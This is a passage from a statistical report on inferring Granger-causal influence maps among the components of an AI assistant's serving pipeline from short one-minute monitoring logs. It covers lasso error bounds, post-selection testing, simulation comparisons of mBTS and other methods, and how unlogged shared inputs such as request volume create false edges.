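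The constant C is a bigger concern for monitoring data, because it grows as the series become more dependent on their past. Suppose each series depends only on its own previous value, with coefficient ρ, and the shocks are independent and equally large. Basu and Michailidis's formulas then make C about ten times as large at ρ = 0.5 as at ρ = 0, and about 550 times as large at ρ = 0.9. A backlog that takes many minutes to clear could easily have a ρ of 0.9. Basu and Michailidis believe the bound is too pessimistic for strongly dependent series. In their simulations with 200 predictors, stronger dependence between the predictors clearly increased the error in short samples, but the difference faded as the samples grew.

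### From small errors to the right edges

An estimate can rank the edges well even when its coefficients are inaccurate. Basu and Michailidis simulated 30 series over 120 rows, with 5 to 10 per cent of the possible edges present. In the easiest of the settings with two blocks of correlated shocks, the lasso's total error was 83 per cent of the size of the true coefficients. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.82, which means roughly that a true edge ranked above an absent one 82 per cent of the time. When the correlation between shocks in the same block rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the area fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

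The assistant's shocks are probably correlated too, because a burst of requests can hit several components within the same minute. A version of the lasso that estimates and accounts for this correlation kept the figure at 0.85 in both cases.

Recovering exactly the right set of edges requires further conditions, one of which is that the true nonzero coefficients are large enough to detect. If the total error in an equation's coefficients is at most 0.37, the lasso cannot have set a true coefficient of 0.5 to zero, because that alone would be an error of 0.5, but it could have set a coefficient of 0.3 to zero. Theorems on edge recovery therefore require a minimum size for the true nonzero coefficients. An operator cannot check this assumption from the log, because the coefficients that would violate it are too small to detect.

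Basu and Michailidis limit the number of false coefficients without assuming a minimum size for the true ones. If the analyst deletes every estimate smaller than λ, at most 192/α false coefficients remain for every true one, where α measures how distinct the candidates are from one another. This limit does not rise with the number of series. But for series scaled to a variance of 1, α is at most 0.5, so the limit is at least 384 false coefficients for every true one. The assistant has only about twelve absent coefficients for every true one, so the limit would be met even if the analyst kept all of them.

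The other condition is that irrelevant series do not resemble the relevant ones too closely. Suppose the model's latency rises with the router's backlog and the retriever's backlog, which are unrelated to each other. The log also contains the memory store's call count, which has no effect on latency but equals 0.6 times the router's backlog plus 0.6 times the retriever's, plus noise. The two backlogs and the call count each have a variance of 1.

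The penalty shrinks the two true coefficients, so the unexplained part of the latency still contains a little of each backlog. The average product of this unexplained part with each backlog is λ, so its average product with the call count is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. The lasso leaves a candidate out only if this product is within λ of zero, so it adds the call count, however long the log is. With weights of 0.4, the product would be 0.8λ and the call count would stay out. Statisticians call the requirement that the product stay within λ of zero for every false candidate the irrepresentable condition. In a long log the false coefficient is small, so a threshold or a test can still remove it.

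### Why p-values after selection are too small

The usual F-test is valid only for a candidate chosen before anyone looked at the data, so testing the selected values on the same rows used to select them can produce false edges. Suppose none of the eighty candidates influences the target and they are unrelated to one another. The chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98 per cent. An analyst who picks the strongest candidate and then tests it at the 5 per cent level will therefore almost always find a significant edge.

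Selection can also cause errors by leaving out a variable that has a real influence. Suppose the router's backlog has no influence on the model's latency, but the retriever's backlog has a weak influence, with a coefficient of 0.15. The two backlogs have a correlation of 0.7, and the backlogs and the forecast errors all have a variance of 1. To test the router's influence, an analyst keeps its backlog in the equation and uses BIC to decide whether to include the retriever's.

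With 196 rows, BIC drops the retriever in about four logs out of five. The router's coefficient then picks up part of the retriever's effect. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so a test at the 5 per cent level finds a false edge about 31 per cent of the time. A longer log would make the retriever's coefficient detectable, but a coefficient half as large would cause the same problem in a log four times as long.

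Hecq and colleagues trace this problem to work by Leeb and Pötscher. For any fixed system, the usual normal approximation becomes accurate as the log grows. But at any given log length, it is still inaccurate for some possible systems, because they have coefficients just too small to detect with that much data.

### Post-double selection

The post-double-selection test of Hecq and colleagues avoids the error in this example by selecting control variables for the source as well as the target. Selection for the target may miss the retriever, but selection for the router will almost certainly include it, because the two backlogs are strongly correlated. The retriever then enters the final regression, and its effect is no longer attributed to the router.

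Hecq and colleagues proved that the test's false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the log grows, uniformly over all systems that meet their assumptions. Their proof does not require a minimum coefficient size, and it allows the lasso to keep making selection mistakes as long as it selects few variables and predicts well.

They regard sparsity as the most restrictive assumption. The target must depend on only a few past values, and predicting the source must require only a few past values of the other series. The first condition is plausible for a pipeline in which each component exchanges messages with only a few others. The second is harder to judge when every metric varies with the number of requests.

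The number of series the guarantees allow also depends on the distribution of the shocks. It can grow almost exponentially with the number of rows if the shocks are normal, but only as a power of the number of rows if they are heavy-tailed, as when response times are occasionally very long. The basic test also requires forecast errors to have constant variance, but Hecq and colleagues provide a version that doesn't.

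The theorem also requires the prediction error of the selection step to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.27 for the assistant's log of 200 rows. The lasso's rate given above is 0.37, ignoring constants, so the log is probably too short for the theorem to be a reliable guide, and simulations are more informative. Hecq and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per setting. The table shows results for 20 series, a maximum lag of 1 and a penalty chosen by BIC. Power is the share of runs in which the test found a true influence.

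| Simulated system | True coefficient | Power, 100 rows | Power, 200 rows | Power, 500 rows | False positives, 200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each series depends mainly on itself | 0.2 | 55.1% | 88.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Every series influences every other, more weakly with distance | −0.16 | 39.8% | 67.4% | 97.5% | 5.9% |
| Separate blocks of five series | 0.15 | 37.0% | 62.0% | 94.6% | 5.6% |

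The false-positive rates stay close to the intended 5 per cent, even in the second system, which is not sparse. A pairwise test reached 45 per cent on a system that was not sparse.

The encouraging power figures apply to a single test chosen in advance, but the assistant needs 380 tests. By a normal approximation, power of 88 per cent at the 5 per cent level falls to about 25 per cent at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00013. If the false discovery rate procedure accepts thirty edges, its threshold is 0.0039 and the power is about 60 per cent. Testing four lags together instead of one would usually lower power further.

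Hecq and colleagues also applied the test to the daily volatility of 30 US stocks. Each stock had three past terms (the previous day, week and month), so each equation had about ninety candidate terms, similar to the assistant's. With 2,236 trading days of data, pairwise tests found 803 edges, the full VAR found 44, and post-double selection found 54, including 43 of the full VAR's 44.

With only 284 days of data, the full VAR found 5 edges, post-double selection found 91 and pairwise tests found 85. Post-double selection and pairwise tests had only 14 edges in common. The agreement in the long sample is good evidence that post-double selection approximates the full conditional test. The 91 edges from the short sample are harder to assess because the true network is unknown. Hecq and colleagues tested at the 1 per cent level without correcting for the number of pairs, so about nine edges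 would be expected by chance.

### A test with guarantees for finite logs

Das and Babadi prove results for a log of a given length instead of one that grows without limit. They fit the lasso once with the source's past and once without it, using the same λ, and compute

T = (mean squared error without the source / mean squared error with the source) − 1

If λ is zero, T equals exp(F) − 1, where F is the Granger causality index. For sparse, stable systems with normal shocks, the theorem shows that, with high probability, some threshold for T separates sources with no influence from sources whose squared coefficients add up to at least a constant times s · ln(Kp)/n. λ must be large enough to prevent overfitting, but if it is too large, the two fits become hard to tell apart.

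The constants again depend on the unknown system. Das and Babadi work them out for one example process with two series and explain that more series would change them slightly. Using the example's constants with the assistant's dimensions gives a rough idea of the requirements:

- The theorem needs at least 640 rows. At that length, it covers only sources whose combined coefficient (the square root of the sum of squares) is at least 0.46.
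- The bound on the probability of failure stays above 1, and is therefore empty, until the log has at least 8,700 rows.
- A separate result that limits the false-positive rate needs about 20,800 rows, or two weeks of one-minute data.

Das and Babadi acknowledge that such large constants may restrict the benefit to large samples, but in their simulations the test needed much less data than the constants suggest. The simulations used two series and a maximum lag of 100, so each equation had 200 coefficients. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test identified the correct direction of influence from 250 rows onwards. Ordinary least squares needed at least 400 rows to distinguish the two directions.

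But the main coefficient was 0.5, which is larger than many that an operator would want to find. A hidden third series also influenced the other two, with coefficients of at most 0.05, so the result is weak evidence about a strong shared input such as request volume.

### Debiased coefficients and longer horizons

Debiasing, the correction for shrinkage that Uematsu and Yamagata use, works on one coefficient at a time. For each candidate x, the analyst runs another lasso that predicts x from the other candidates, and keeps the residual z, the part of x that the others do not explain. The corrected coefficient is

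debiased coefficient = lasso coefficient + Σ_t z(t) · r(t) / Σ_t z(t) · x(t)

where r is the lasso's error in predicting the target. If the penalty has shrunk a coefficient from 0.30 to 0.20, then r still contains 0.10 · x, and the correction adds back about 0.10. It does the same for a coefficient that the lasso has wrongly set to zero. Every candidate thus gets an estimate with an approximately normal distribution, whether or not the lasso selected it. For the assistant this takes eighty additional lasso fits, which all twenty equations can share.

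The approximation requires more sparsity than good prediction does. According to *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), a review of the method for ordinary regression, s must be small compared with √n divided by the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the assistant, this ratio is √196/ln(80), or about 3.2, while s is 6. The theory has no sharp cutoff, but raising the ratio to twice s would take about 2,800 rows, or nearly two days of data.

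Testing several debiased coefficients together, such as all four lags of one source, requires a result about their joint distribution. *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) proves that, for a class of time series regressions, the errors of a fixed number of debiased coefficients are jointly normal and uncorrelated in the limit.

*Joint modeling and inference of multiple-subject high-dimensional sparse vector autoregressive models* (2025) combines evidence across separate recordings by summing the squared standardised coefficients and comparing the total with a chi-square distribution. An operator could treat logs from five days as five recordings. If an edge's coefficient were 1.8 standard errors from zero each day, it would not be significant at the 5 per cent level on any single day, but the combined p-value would be about 0.006. This assumes the days are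 independent and each log is long enough for the normal approximation.

Gao, Liu and Peng (2026), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection*, study forecasts many steps ahead in systems with many series. A local projection regresses the value of a series h steps ahead directly on current and past values, with a separate regression for each h. As they note, Adamek and colleagues had already applied the debiased lasso to such regressions. Their own contribution is a set of results for long horizons, which rest on estimating a large covariance matrix. Local projections address a gap in the one-step test, which gives the router no arrow to the model in the chain from router to retriever to model. Two steps ahead, the equations of that chain give

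model(t + 2) = 0.25 · model(t) + 0.5 · retriever(t) + 1 · router(t) + new shocks

The router's coefficient is 0 at one step and 1 at two steps. An operator who wants to know what a faulty router will affect later needs the two-step coefficient. Gao and colleagues show that such coefficients equal the system's responses to a shock, provided that a shock to one series does not reach another within the same row. That condition is doubtful for the assistant's one-minute rows.

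The theory also requires d⁴ · ln(K)/n to approach zero, where d measures how much the effects of shocks add up over time. If each series depended only on its own previous value, d⁴ · ln(K)/n would be 0.24 for the assistant at ρ = 0.5 but about 150 at ρ = 0.9. As with the lasso bound, persistent backlogs could require a log far longer than 200 rows.

### Whether any of this covers mBTS

None of these theorems covers mBTS in its usual form. Basu and Michailidis, like Das and Babadi, analyse the lasso, and the debiased estimates described here start from it. The theorem of Hecq and colleagues comes closest because it allows any selection method that keeps few variables and predicts well enough. An analyst could run mBTS once for the target and once for each lag of the source, then pool the selected values. The theorem would apply to this version if someone proved that the prediction error of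 mBTS shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

The usual procedure runs mBTS only for the target, so it can drop a weak influence and attribute the effect to a correlated series, as in the example of the router and the retriever. The randomisation test accounts for chance selections if the analyst repeats the selection on every swapped copy of the source. But swapping the pieces also destroys the source's correlation with the omitted series, so the copies do not reproduce the misattribution and the test cannot correct for it. The case for mBTS therefore rests on its performance in simulations.

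### Which edges the theorems treat as true

All these results are about forecasting the series in the log. Suppose the log omits request volume, and the router reacts to it a minute before the model does. The router's true coefficient in the best linear forecast of the model's latency is then nonzero, so an edge from router to model is a correct detection under the theorems, even though changing the router might not affect the model.

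The omission also undermines an assumption of the theorems because, as Elvira explains, when a log contains only some of the series in a VAR, those series generally don't follow a VAR with a finite maximum lag. Even when every assumption holds, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent applies only to predictive edges. None of the theorems limits how often an operator would be wrong to expect that changing one component will change another.

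## Simulations in which the true influences are known

Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis tested how often mBTS is right by generating data from known equations, running each method on the data and comparing the edges it found with those in the equations. They did this 1,000 times for each linear system. Every method ended with an F-test at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, so differences in the results come from how each method selected past values.

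### Four and five series

In the five-series system, each series depends on its own past and on one or two others, with delays of one to four rows. Seven of the 20 ordered pairs have a true edge. With 100 rows and a maximum lag of 5, the average results were:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | True edges found, of 7 | False edges, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBTS | 0.823 | 0.935 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
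| Lasso with covariance test | 0.673 | 0.977 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Full VAR | 0.556 | 0.984 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Top-down, series by series | 0.937 | 0.762 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

mBTS made the fewest mistakes overall, about two per run. Raising the maximum lag to 10 hardly affected it, but the sensitivity of the full VAR fell to 0.156, or about one true edge in seven. Top-down elimination became nearly useless in another way, reporting about eight of the 13 absent edges. An engineer rarely knows the longest delay in a system, so it matters that mBTS tolerates a generous maximum lag.

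The weakness of mBTS was false edges. In 26.3 per cent of runs it reported an edge from series 2 to series 3, which does not exist. The lasso and the full VAR reported no absent edge in more than about 5 per cent of runs. The equations suggest a reason:

X2(t) = 0.4 · X2(t − 1) − 0.3 · X1(t − 4) + 0.4 · X5(t − 2) + u2(t)

X3(t) = 0.5 · X3(t − 1) − 0.7 · X3(t − 2) − 0.3 · X5(t − 3) + u3(t)

Series 5 drives both series 2 and series 3, but its effect reaches series 2 one row earlier. X2(t − 1) therefore contains 0.4 · X5(t − 3), the past value of series 5 that X3(t) depends on. mBTS can add X2(t − 1) as a substitute before it reaches X5(t − 3), and then keeps X2(t − 1). The same could happen in the assistant, even with request volume in the log, if a rush of requests reached the retriever a minute before it reached the model.

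The final F-test removes some of these mistakes. When Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis skipped it and counted every selected source as an edge, mBTS found 0.3 more true edges and 1.5 more false edges per run.

The four-series system has four true edges and stronger influences, with coefficients of 0.4 to 0.65. With 50 rows and a maximum lag of 5, mBTS had a sensitivity of 0.916 and a specificity of 0.947. The lasso had 0.774 and 0.976, and the full VAR had 0.727 and 0.976. At 100 rows, the full VAR had a sensitivity of 0.993 and a specificity of 0.973, slightly better overall than mBTS. The 50-row log has 2.25 usable rows per coefficient and the 100-row log has 4.75, so the benefit of selection can disappear quickly as a log grows.

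### Twenty series and two hundred rows

One test has the same dimensions as the assistant's log, with 20 series, 200 rows and a maximum lag of 4. Of the 380 ordered pairs of series, 38 (a tenth) have a true edge and 342 do not. The table converts the published averages into counts. The precision figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages. The runs with 500 rows used a maximum lag of 5.

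| Rows | Method | Sensitivity | True edges found, of 38 | False edges, of 342 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | mBTS | 0.238 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 71% |
| 100 | Lasso | 0.091 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 83% |
| 100 | Full VAR | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| 200 | mBTS | 0.506 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 200 | Lasso | 0.258 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 200 | Full VAR | 0.064 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 88% |
| 500 | mBTS | 0.959 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 93% |
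| 500 | Lasso | 0.791 | 30.1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 500 | Full VAR | 0.775 | 29.5 | 1.7 | 95% |

With 200 rows, mBTS returns about 21 edges, of which 19 are true and one or two are false. An analyst with such a log could be fairly confident in any edge it returns.

A missing edge is much weaker evidence. Of the roughly 359 pairs that the map leaves out, about 19, or 5 per cent, have a true edge. The share among all pairs is 10 per cent, so a missing edge only halves the probability that a true one exists. If an engineer already thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the memory store influences the model, a missing edge lowers it to about 33 per cent, which isn't enough to rule the influence out. This assumes that the influence is as easy to detect as the average one in the simulation.

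Five more hours of logging would bring the log to 500 rows. With that many, mBTS misses only one or two of the 38 true edges, and fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs for which it reports no edge actually have one.

Halving the log to 100 rows lowers precision as well as sensitivity. Nearly 30 per cent of the edges that mBTS reports are then false, far above the intended 5 per cent, probably because the F-test uses the same rows as the selection. An analyst with a very short log therefore cannot rely on the chosen false discovery rate.

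These figures also depend on how strong the influences are. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis set the nonzero coefficients to one and shrank them until the system was stable. With about six positive coefficients per equation, their average cannot be much above 0.17. Stronger influences should be easier to find in 200 rows, and the influences that mBTS misses are probably the weaker ones.

Bottom-up selection had a slightly higher overall score than mBTS on this system at all three log lengths. With 200 rows, it found about 22 true edges and 3 false ones. So trying recent lags first is not essential to a good result. Starting from an empty model seems to matter more, because top-down elimination did badly in the short logs. With 200 rows, its series-by-series version found 30 true edges but also 57 false ones.

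Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis also applied the methods to 44-channel brain recordings from a patient with epilepsy, where nobody knows the true edges. Each two-second window gave 400 rows. Across eight episodes of abnormal electrical discharge, the average connection strength estimated with mBTS clearly rose during the discharge and fell afterwards. The lasso and bottom-up selection also showed this pattern, but the full VAR did not. A map that misses many edges may therefore still reveal that a system has changed, which could help an operator compare the hours before and after an incident.

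### Short logs in other groups' simulations

The main evidence for mBTS comes from people who helped develop it. Kugiumtzis co-wrote the original study, the 2019 evaluation by Siggiridou, Koutlis and colleagues, and a 2020 comparison discussed below. Three simulation studies from 2026 share no authors with these. They test other sparse methods on similar problems but do not rerun mBTS.

Fesanghary (2026), in *CEDAR*, proposes a method that first screens the possible lags for each pair of series with a measure of nonlinear correlation. It then runs a small number of conditional independence tests on the lags that remain, and ends with a check similar to PCMCI's. One of the test systems has 11 series and 17 true edges, with coefficients of 0.25 to 0.6 in absolute value. An edge counted as correct only if its lag was also right. These are averages over ten runs:

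| Rows | Precision | Sensitivity | True edges found, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 55% | 9.4 |
| 200 | 97% | 82% | 14.0 |
| 500 | 97% | 96% | 16.3 |

Here too, most reported edges are true even in a short log, and extra rows mainly reduce the number of missed edges. Random networks of 20 series, in which about half the influences were nonlinear, were harder. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect map, was 0.63 at 100 rows and 0.77 at 200. In most settings with up to 200 rows, CEDAR did as well as or better than PCMCI+, a later version of PCMCI, but its lead was usually only a few hundredths, and PCMCI+ caught up at 500 rows.

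The poor lasso results above may not apply to the lasso in general. In the same study, Fesanghary also tested an older procedure in which a cross-validated lasso selects the lag for each pair and two independence tests determine whether to keep it. On eight test problems with 11 to 40 series, its sensitivity was between 0.64 and 0.86, but its average precision was only 0.34. The lasso tested by Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis instead had high precision and low sensitivity.

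The lasso is not the only difference between the two procedures. The older one also does not correct for the number of pairs or make a final check for indirect edges. Even so, the contrast suggests that the low sensitivity comes largely from the covariance test, which discards all but the clearest coefficients. Neither comparison included post-double selection, which has better theoretical support.

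Adedayo (2026), in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC*, independently tested CEDAR in a comparison of eight methods on 2,700 simulated sparse VARs with 5, 10 or 20 series and 250, 500 or 1,000 rows. CEDAR had an average precision of 97 per cent and a sensitivity of 80 per cent. On average, 31 per cent of the pairs in these networks had a true edge, three times the share in the 20-series system above, which makes high precision easier to reach.

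Adedayo scored most of the methods on how well they ranked the possible edges, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average precision as more edges are accepted from the top of the list. The best score, 0.964, went to a version of PCMCI+ that analyses 200 resampled copies of the data and ranks edges by how often they appear. Adedayo's own method, which tests correlations after adjusting for the other series, scored 0.903 with 250 rows and 0.988 with 1,000. It scored 0.976 with five series and 0.925 with twenty. More series and fewer rows lowered its score, but much less than they lowered the sensitivity of mBTS. A method can rank edges well without deciding which ones are significant.

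Reale, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Graphical identification of structural vector autoregressions through lag exclusions*, compare BIC, which mBTS uses, with the stricter extended BIC. In their simulations with 15 to 50 series, the extended version removed 40 to 90 per cent of BIC's errors. Using it in mBTS might improve maps made from 100 rows, where false edges are common. It would probably help little at 200 rows, where mBTS reports only one or two false edges but misses 19 true ones, because a stricter criterion would tend to miss more.

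Their method also draws arrows between values in the same row, inferring their direction from the pattern of lagged influences. Such arrows would be useful for one-minute data, in which cause and effect often share a row, but the method worked badly when the lagged influences were dense. In a system with 28 of 42 possible lagged links, only 49 per cent of the reported same-row arrows were correct at 500 rows. Reale and colleagues attribute the errors to lagged links that the method had missed, so a short log could easily produce arrows that look reliable but point the wrong way.

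### More series than rows

A large deployment may log hundreds of metrics, and an engineer may want a map of the influences between them within an hour of a new release. Aste and Di Matteo (2017), in *Sparse causality network retrieval from short time series*, simulated similar conditions with 100 random systems, each with 100 series, a maximum lag of 5 and between 10 and 20,000 rows. Each system had about 100 true edges among 9,900 ordered pairs.

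They measured influence by conditional transfer entropy, the reduction in uncertainty about the target from knowing the source's past, given everything else. It is the information-theoretic counterpart of conditional Granger causality. In general it also captures nonlinear dependence, but for linear systems with normal shocks the two are equivalent.

The calculation requires the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the series and their lags, which ordinary methods cannot estimate from so few rows. Aste and Di Matteo compared three ways round this. Ridge adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. The graphical lasso (Glasso) applies a lasso penalty to the entries of the inverse. LoGo, which they helped to develop, keeps a sparse network of strong correlations, inverts small groups of variables within it and joins the results. Because there are about 100 true edges, the published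 fractions can be read as counts:

| Rows | Ridge: true / false edges | Glasso: true / false edges | LoGo: true / false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 0 |
| 50 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 37 / 1 |
| 200 | 23 / 0 | 48 / 6 | 61 / 6 |
| 1,000 | 76 / 65 | 62 / 23 | 75 / 15 |

LoGo found more than a third of the true edges with half as many rows as series, and hardly any of the edges it reported were false. But the systems were favourable, because on average only one other series influenced each series, compared with about two in the 20-series system above, and there were no feedback loops. An assistant has such loops when its model calls a tool and then acts on the reply.

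The low number of false edges in short series is also partly luck. Aste and Di Matteo tested each pair at the 1 per cent level without correcting for the number of pairs, which should give about 98 false edges. With 200 rows, the penalties apparently made the test much stricter. With 20,000 rows, the ridge method produced 106 false edges, close to the expected number.

Conditioning on the other series was clearly worthwhile. At 200 rows, it cut LoGo's false edges from 59 to 6 and its true edges only from 63 to 61. At 50 rows, it cut the false edges from 34 to 1 but lost more of the true ones, which fell from 47 to 37.

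Testing was even more important. At 200 rows, counting every nonzero link in the Glasso network as an edge would have given 87 true edges and about 4,000 false ones. Doing the same with LoGo would have given 75 true edges and about 370 false ones. These results are a strong argument against the common practice of skipping the test.

### Nonlinear systems

Most of the systems above are linear, like the models fitted to them, but software is often nonlinear. For example, latency may barely increase with load until a server nears its capacity, and then rise steeply.

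Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis compared the linear methods with PMIME, a nonlinear measure that Kugiumtzis had developed earlier. They used coupled Hénon maps, a chaotic system in which each series depends on squares of past values. Like mBTS, PMIME adds past values one at a time, but it chooses them by how much information they share with the target. Each method was scored on a scale where 1 means no errors and 0 means no better than chance. With 25 series and 1,024 rows, PMIME scored above 0.9, while the linear methods scored low because they reported many false edges. A nonlinear measure that conditions on every past value failed with 15 or more series, so selecting past values matters for nonlinear methods too.

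Papana, Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis (2020), in *Detecting Direct Causality in Multivariate Time Series*, extended the comparison to 14 measures and to coupled maps with up to 100 series. PMIME and a close relative, PTENUE, stayed accurate up to 100 series, but mBTS got steadily worse as the number of series grew. With 20 series, there are 36 true edges and 344 absent ones. From 512 rows, mBTS found 30 true edges and 61 false ones, while PMIME found 34 true edges and 4 false ones. From 4,096 rows, mBTS found 35 true edges but 89 false ones.

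More data made the map worse because a linear model cannot fully describe how one squared value affects another. The past of other series can explain a little of the variation the model misses, and with enough rows even a tiny improvement in the forecast becomes statistically significant. An operator who keeps getting more edges from longer logs therefore has reason to suspect that the model has the wrong form.

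The nonlinear measures were much less impressive on a noisy system that mixed linear and nonlinear influences. It had 20 series, 23 true edges and 357 absent ones. With 2,048 rows, the average counts were:

| Method | True edges found, of 23 | False edges | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTENUE | 20.5 | 29.5 | 41% |
| PMIME | 21.6 | 58.3 | 27% |
| mBTS | 12.7 | 14.2 | 47% |
| Partial conditioning | 13.5 | 26.2 | 34% |

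Partial conditioning, the method of Marinazzo and colleagues, conditions on only a few informative series. All four methods reported more false edges than true ones. Monitoring data are probably closer to this system than to the coupled maps, since random traffic drives them and only some of their influences are nonlinear. If so, switching to a nonlinear measure would find more of the real influences but give the operator more false leads to check.

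The comparison provides little evidence about a log of 200 rows, because its shortest series had 512. Papana and colleagues note that the nonlinear measures need long enough series to perform at their best. They also ran only ten simulations for each system with more than ten series. At the lengths tested, selection hardly matters when the system is small and linear. On the five-series system, mBTS had an average F1 score of 0.964 and the full VAR 0.957.

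Adedayo found a similar reversal in shorter series. CUTS+, a method based on neural networks, ranked edges least accurately on the sparse VARs, scoring 0.810. On a nonlinear system used in weather research, with 10 or 20 series and 250 to 1,000 rows, it scored 0.948 and PCMCI+ scored 0.596. No method was best on both kinds of system, so an analyst has to judge in advance which kind the assistant resembles.

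### Complete logs and known mechanisms

In every linear system that Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis simulated, the log contained all the drivers, the coefficients stayed constant, every influence took at least one full row to act, and the fitted model had the right form. The precision of 93 per cent at 200 rows is therefore an estimate of what mBTS can achieve when all these conditions hold for the assistant's log.

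In the simulations, predictive edges also coincide with direct influence. The computer calculates the next value of series Y from the past of series X, so changing X would change Y. A correct predictive edge therefore also correctly describes what an intervention would do. This no longer holds if the assistant's log leaves out request volume, and the 93 per cent then does not measure how many of the reported edges actually changing a component would confirm.

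## Shared inputs and the false edges they create

If the assistant's log leaves out request volume, a conditional Granger test can produce a strong edge between two components that have no effect on each other.

### Request volume as a hidden input

Let u(t) be the number of requests that arrive in minute t, measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose it is white noise with a variance of 1, so each minute's count is unrelated to the one before. The requests reach the retriever one minute later and the model two minutes later:

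x(t) = u(t − 1) + noise

y(t) = u(t − 2) + noise

Here x is the retriever's load, y is the model's load, and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Neither load appears in the other's equation, so replacing the retriever would not change the model's load.

Suppose the log contains x and y but not u. The model's own past doesn't help to forecast y, because each of its values reflects a different minute's requests. The error variance using only that past is therefore the full variance of y, which is 2. The retriever's previous value, x(t − 1), is u(t − 2) plus noise, and u(t − 2) drives y(t), so adding x improves the forecast. The best forecast is 0.5 · x(t − 1), which reduces the error variance to 1.5. The index is ln(2/1.5) = ln(4/3), or 0.288.

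The likelihood-ratio statistic for this edge is the index multiplied by the number of rows, about 58 for 200 rows. If there were no predictive effect, it would exceed 3.84 in 5 per cent of logs. The Bonferroni limit for the assistant's 380 tests is about 14.6, which the false edge reaches on average after 51 rows. With 800 rows the statistic is about 230, so a longer log makes the false edge look more certain.

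The retriever's load is still a useful warning that the model is about to get busy. The false arrow also looks plausible because it runs from the component that requests reach first to the one they reach later, which is usually the order in an architecture diagram.

Adding u to the log removes the edge, because x(t − 1) contains no information about y(t) beyond u(t − 2). This works only if the model reaches back far enough and the log measures the right quantity:

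| Log used to forecast the model's load | Index, retriever → model | Statistic at 200 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever and model only | 0.288 | 58 |
| Request volume added, maximum lag of 2 or more | 0 | about 1, by chance |
| Request volume added, maximum lag of 1 | 0.288 | 58 |
| Request volume added with an error variance of 0.5 | 0.065 | 13 |

The last row could describe a log that counts requests when the real load depends on their length. The count is a good substitute for the true input, but the retriever's load contains information the count lacks.

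Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, simulated the effect of delays. With 100 rows, hidden inputs that reached two series at the same time did not disturb the ordinary Granger test, while inputs that reached one series later than the other produced false edges. The result for simultaneous arrival depends on the input having no memory. Suppose u keeps its variance of 1 but depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.9, as request volume might during a busy morning, and reaches both components after one minute. Each load's past then helps to estimate the current level of demand, and the index is about 0.055 in both directions.

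### Hidden common causes and hidden intermediate steps

A log can look exactly the same when the retriever really does influence the model. Suppose that x is white noise with a variance of 2, and that the engineer forgot to log the reranker:

reranker(t) = 0.5 · x(t) + noise with a variance of 0.5

y(t) = reranker(t − 1) + noise with a variance of 1

The model's load again has a variance of 2, and the best forecast is again 0.5 · x(t − 1) with an error variance of 1.5. If all the noise is normally distributed, x and y have exactly the same joint distribution as in the request-volume example, so no test that uses only these two series can distinguish the systems, however long the log is.

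An intervention would distinguish the system with the hidden reranker from the one with the hidden request volume. Reducing the retriever's load by one unit would reduce the model's load by half a unit in the first system and leave it unchanged in the second. A trace might not distinguish them, because requests may pass from the retriever through the reranker to the model in both systems.

### Shared inputs that a deployment can log

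The most reliable remedy is to record the shared inputs. Four of them are usually available:

- Request volume, counted where requests enter the system. The number of requests the router completes is a worse measure, because it also depends on how well the router is working.
- Prompt mix, such as the share of requests of each type and the average prompt length.
- Release times, recorded as a series that changes from 0 to 1 when a new model version, system prompt or routing rule goes live.
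- Hardware load, such as processor and memory use on each machine.

Other inputs are easy to miss. Another team's jobs may run on the same machines, or an outside model provider may slow down. A customer's software may resend every request that times out. A news story may change what people ask about without changing the number or type of requests.

The analyst can treat a logged input as exogenous, meaning it helps predict the components but has no equation of its own. *VARX Granger analysis* describes such models and points out that conditional Granger causality corresponds to them. Earlier software used exogenous inputs only to remove false edges, whereas this approach also estimates the inputs' effects at several delays. For the assistant, these estimates would show which components respond most to a rush of requests.

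The components affect hardware load, so it does not quite fit this description. If a busy retriever slows the model by using up a shared processor, hardware load is an intermediate step. Including it would remove the arrow from retriever to model, even though limiting the retriever's work would speed up the model.

Including request volume can also hide a true edge. Marinazzo and colleagues note this risk when some of the series are redundant. Suppose the retriever's load is request volume plus noise with a variance of 0.1, and it affects the model's load with a coefficient of 0.5. If the model's own noise has a variance of 1, the index is 0.243 without request volume in the log and 0.025 with it. At 200 rows, the statistic drops from 49 to 5, which is too small to be significant after correcting for 380 tests.

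### How selection can drop a logged input

Recording request volume does not guarantee that it stays in a sparse model. The lasso is especially likely to drop it when the input acts over several minutes and one of its effects summarises them. Suppose both loads build up over four minutes:

x(t) = 0.5 · [u(t) + u(t − 1) + u(t − 2) + u(t − 3)] + noise with a variance of 0.25

y(t) = 0.5 · [u(t − 1) + u(t − 2) + u(t − 3) + u(t − 4)] + noise with a variance of 1

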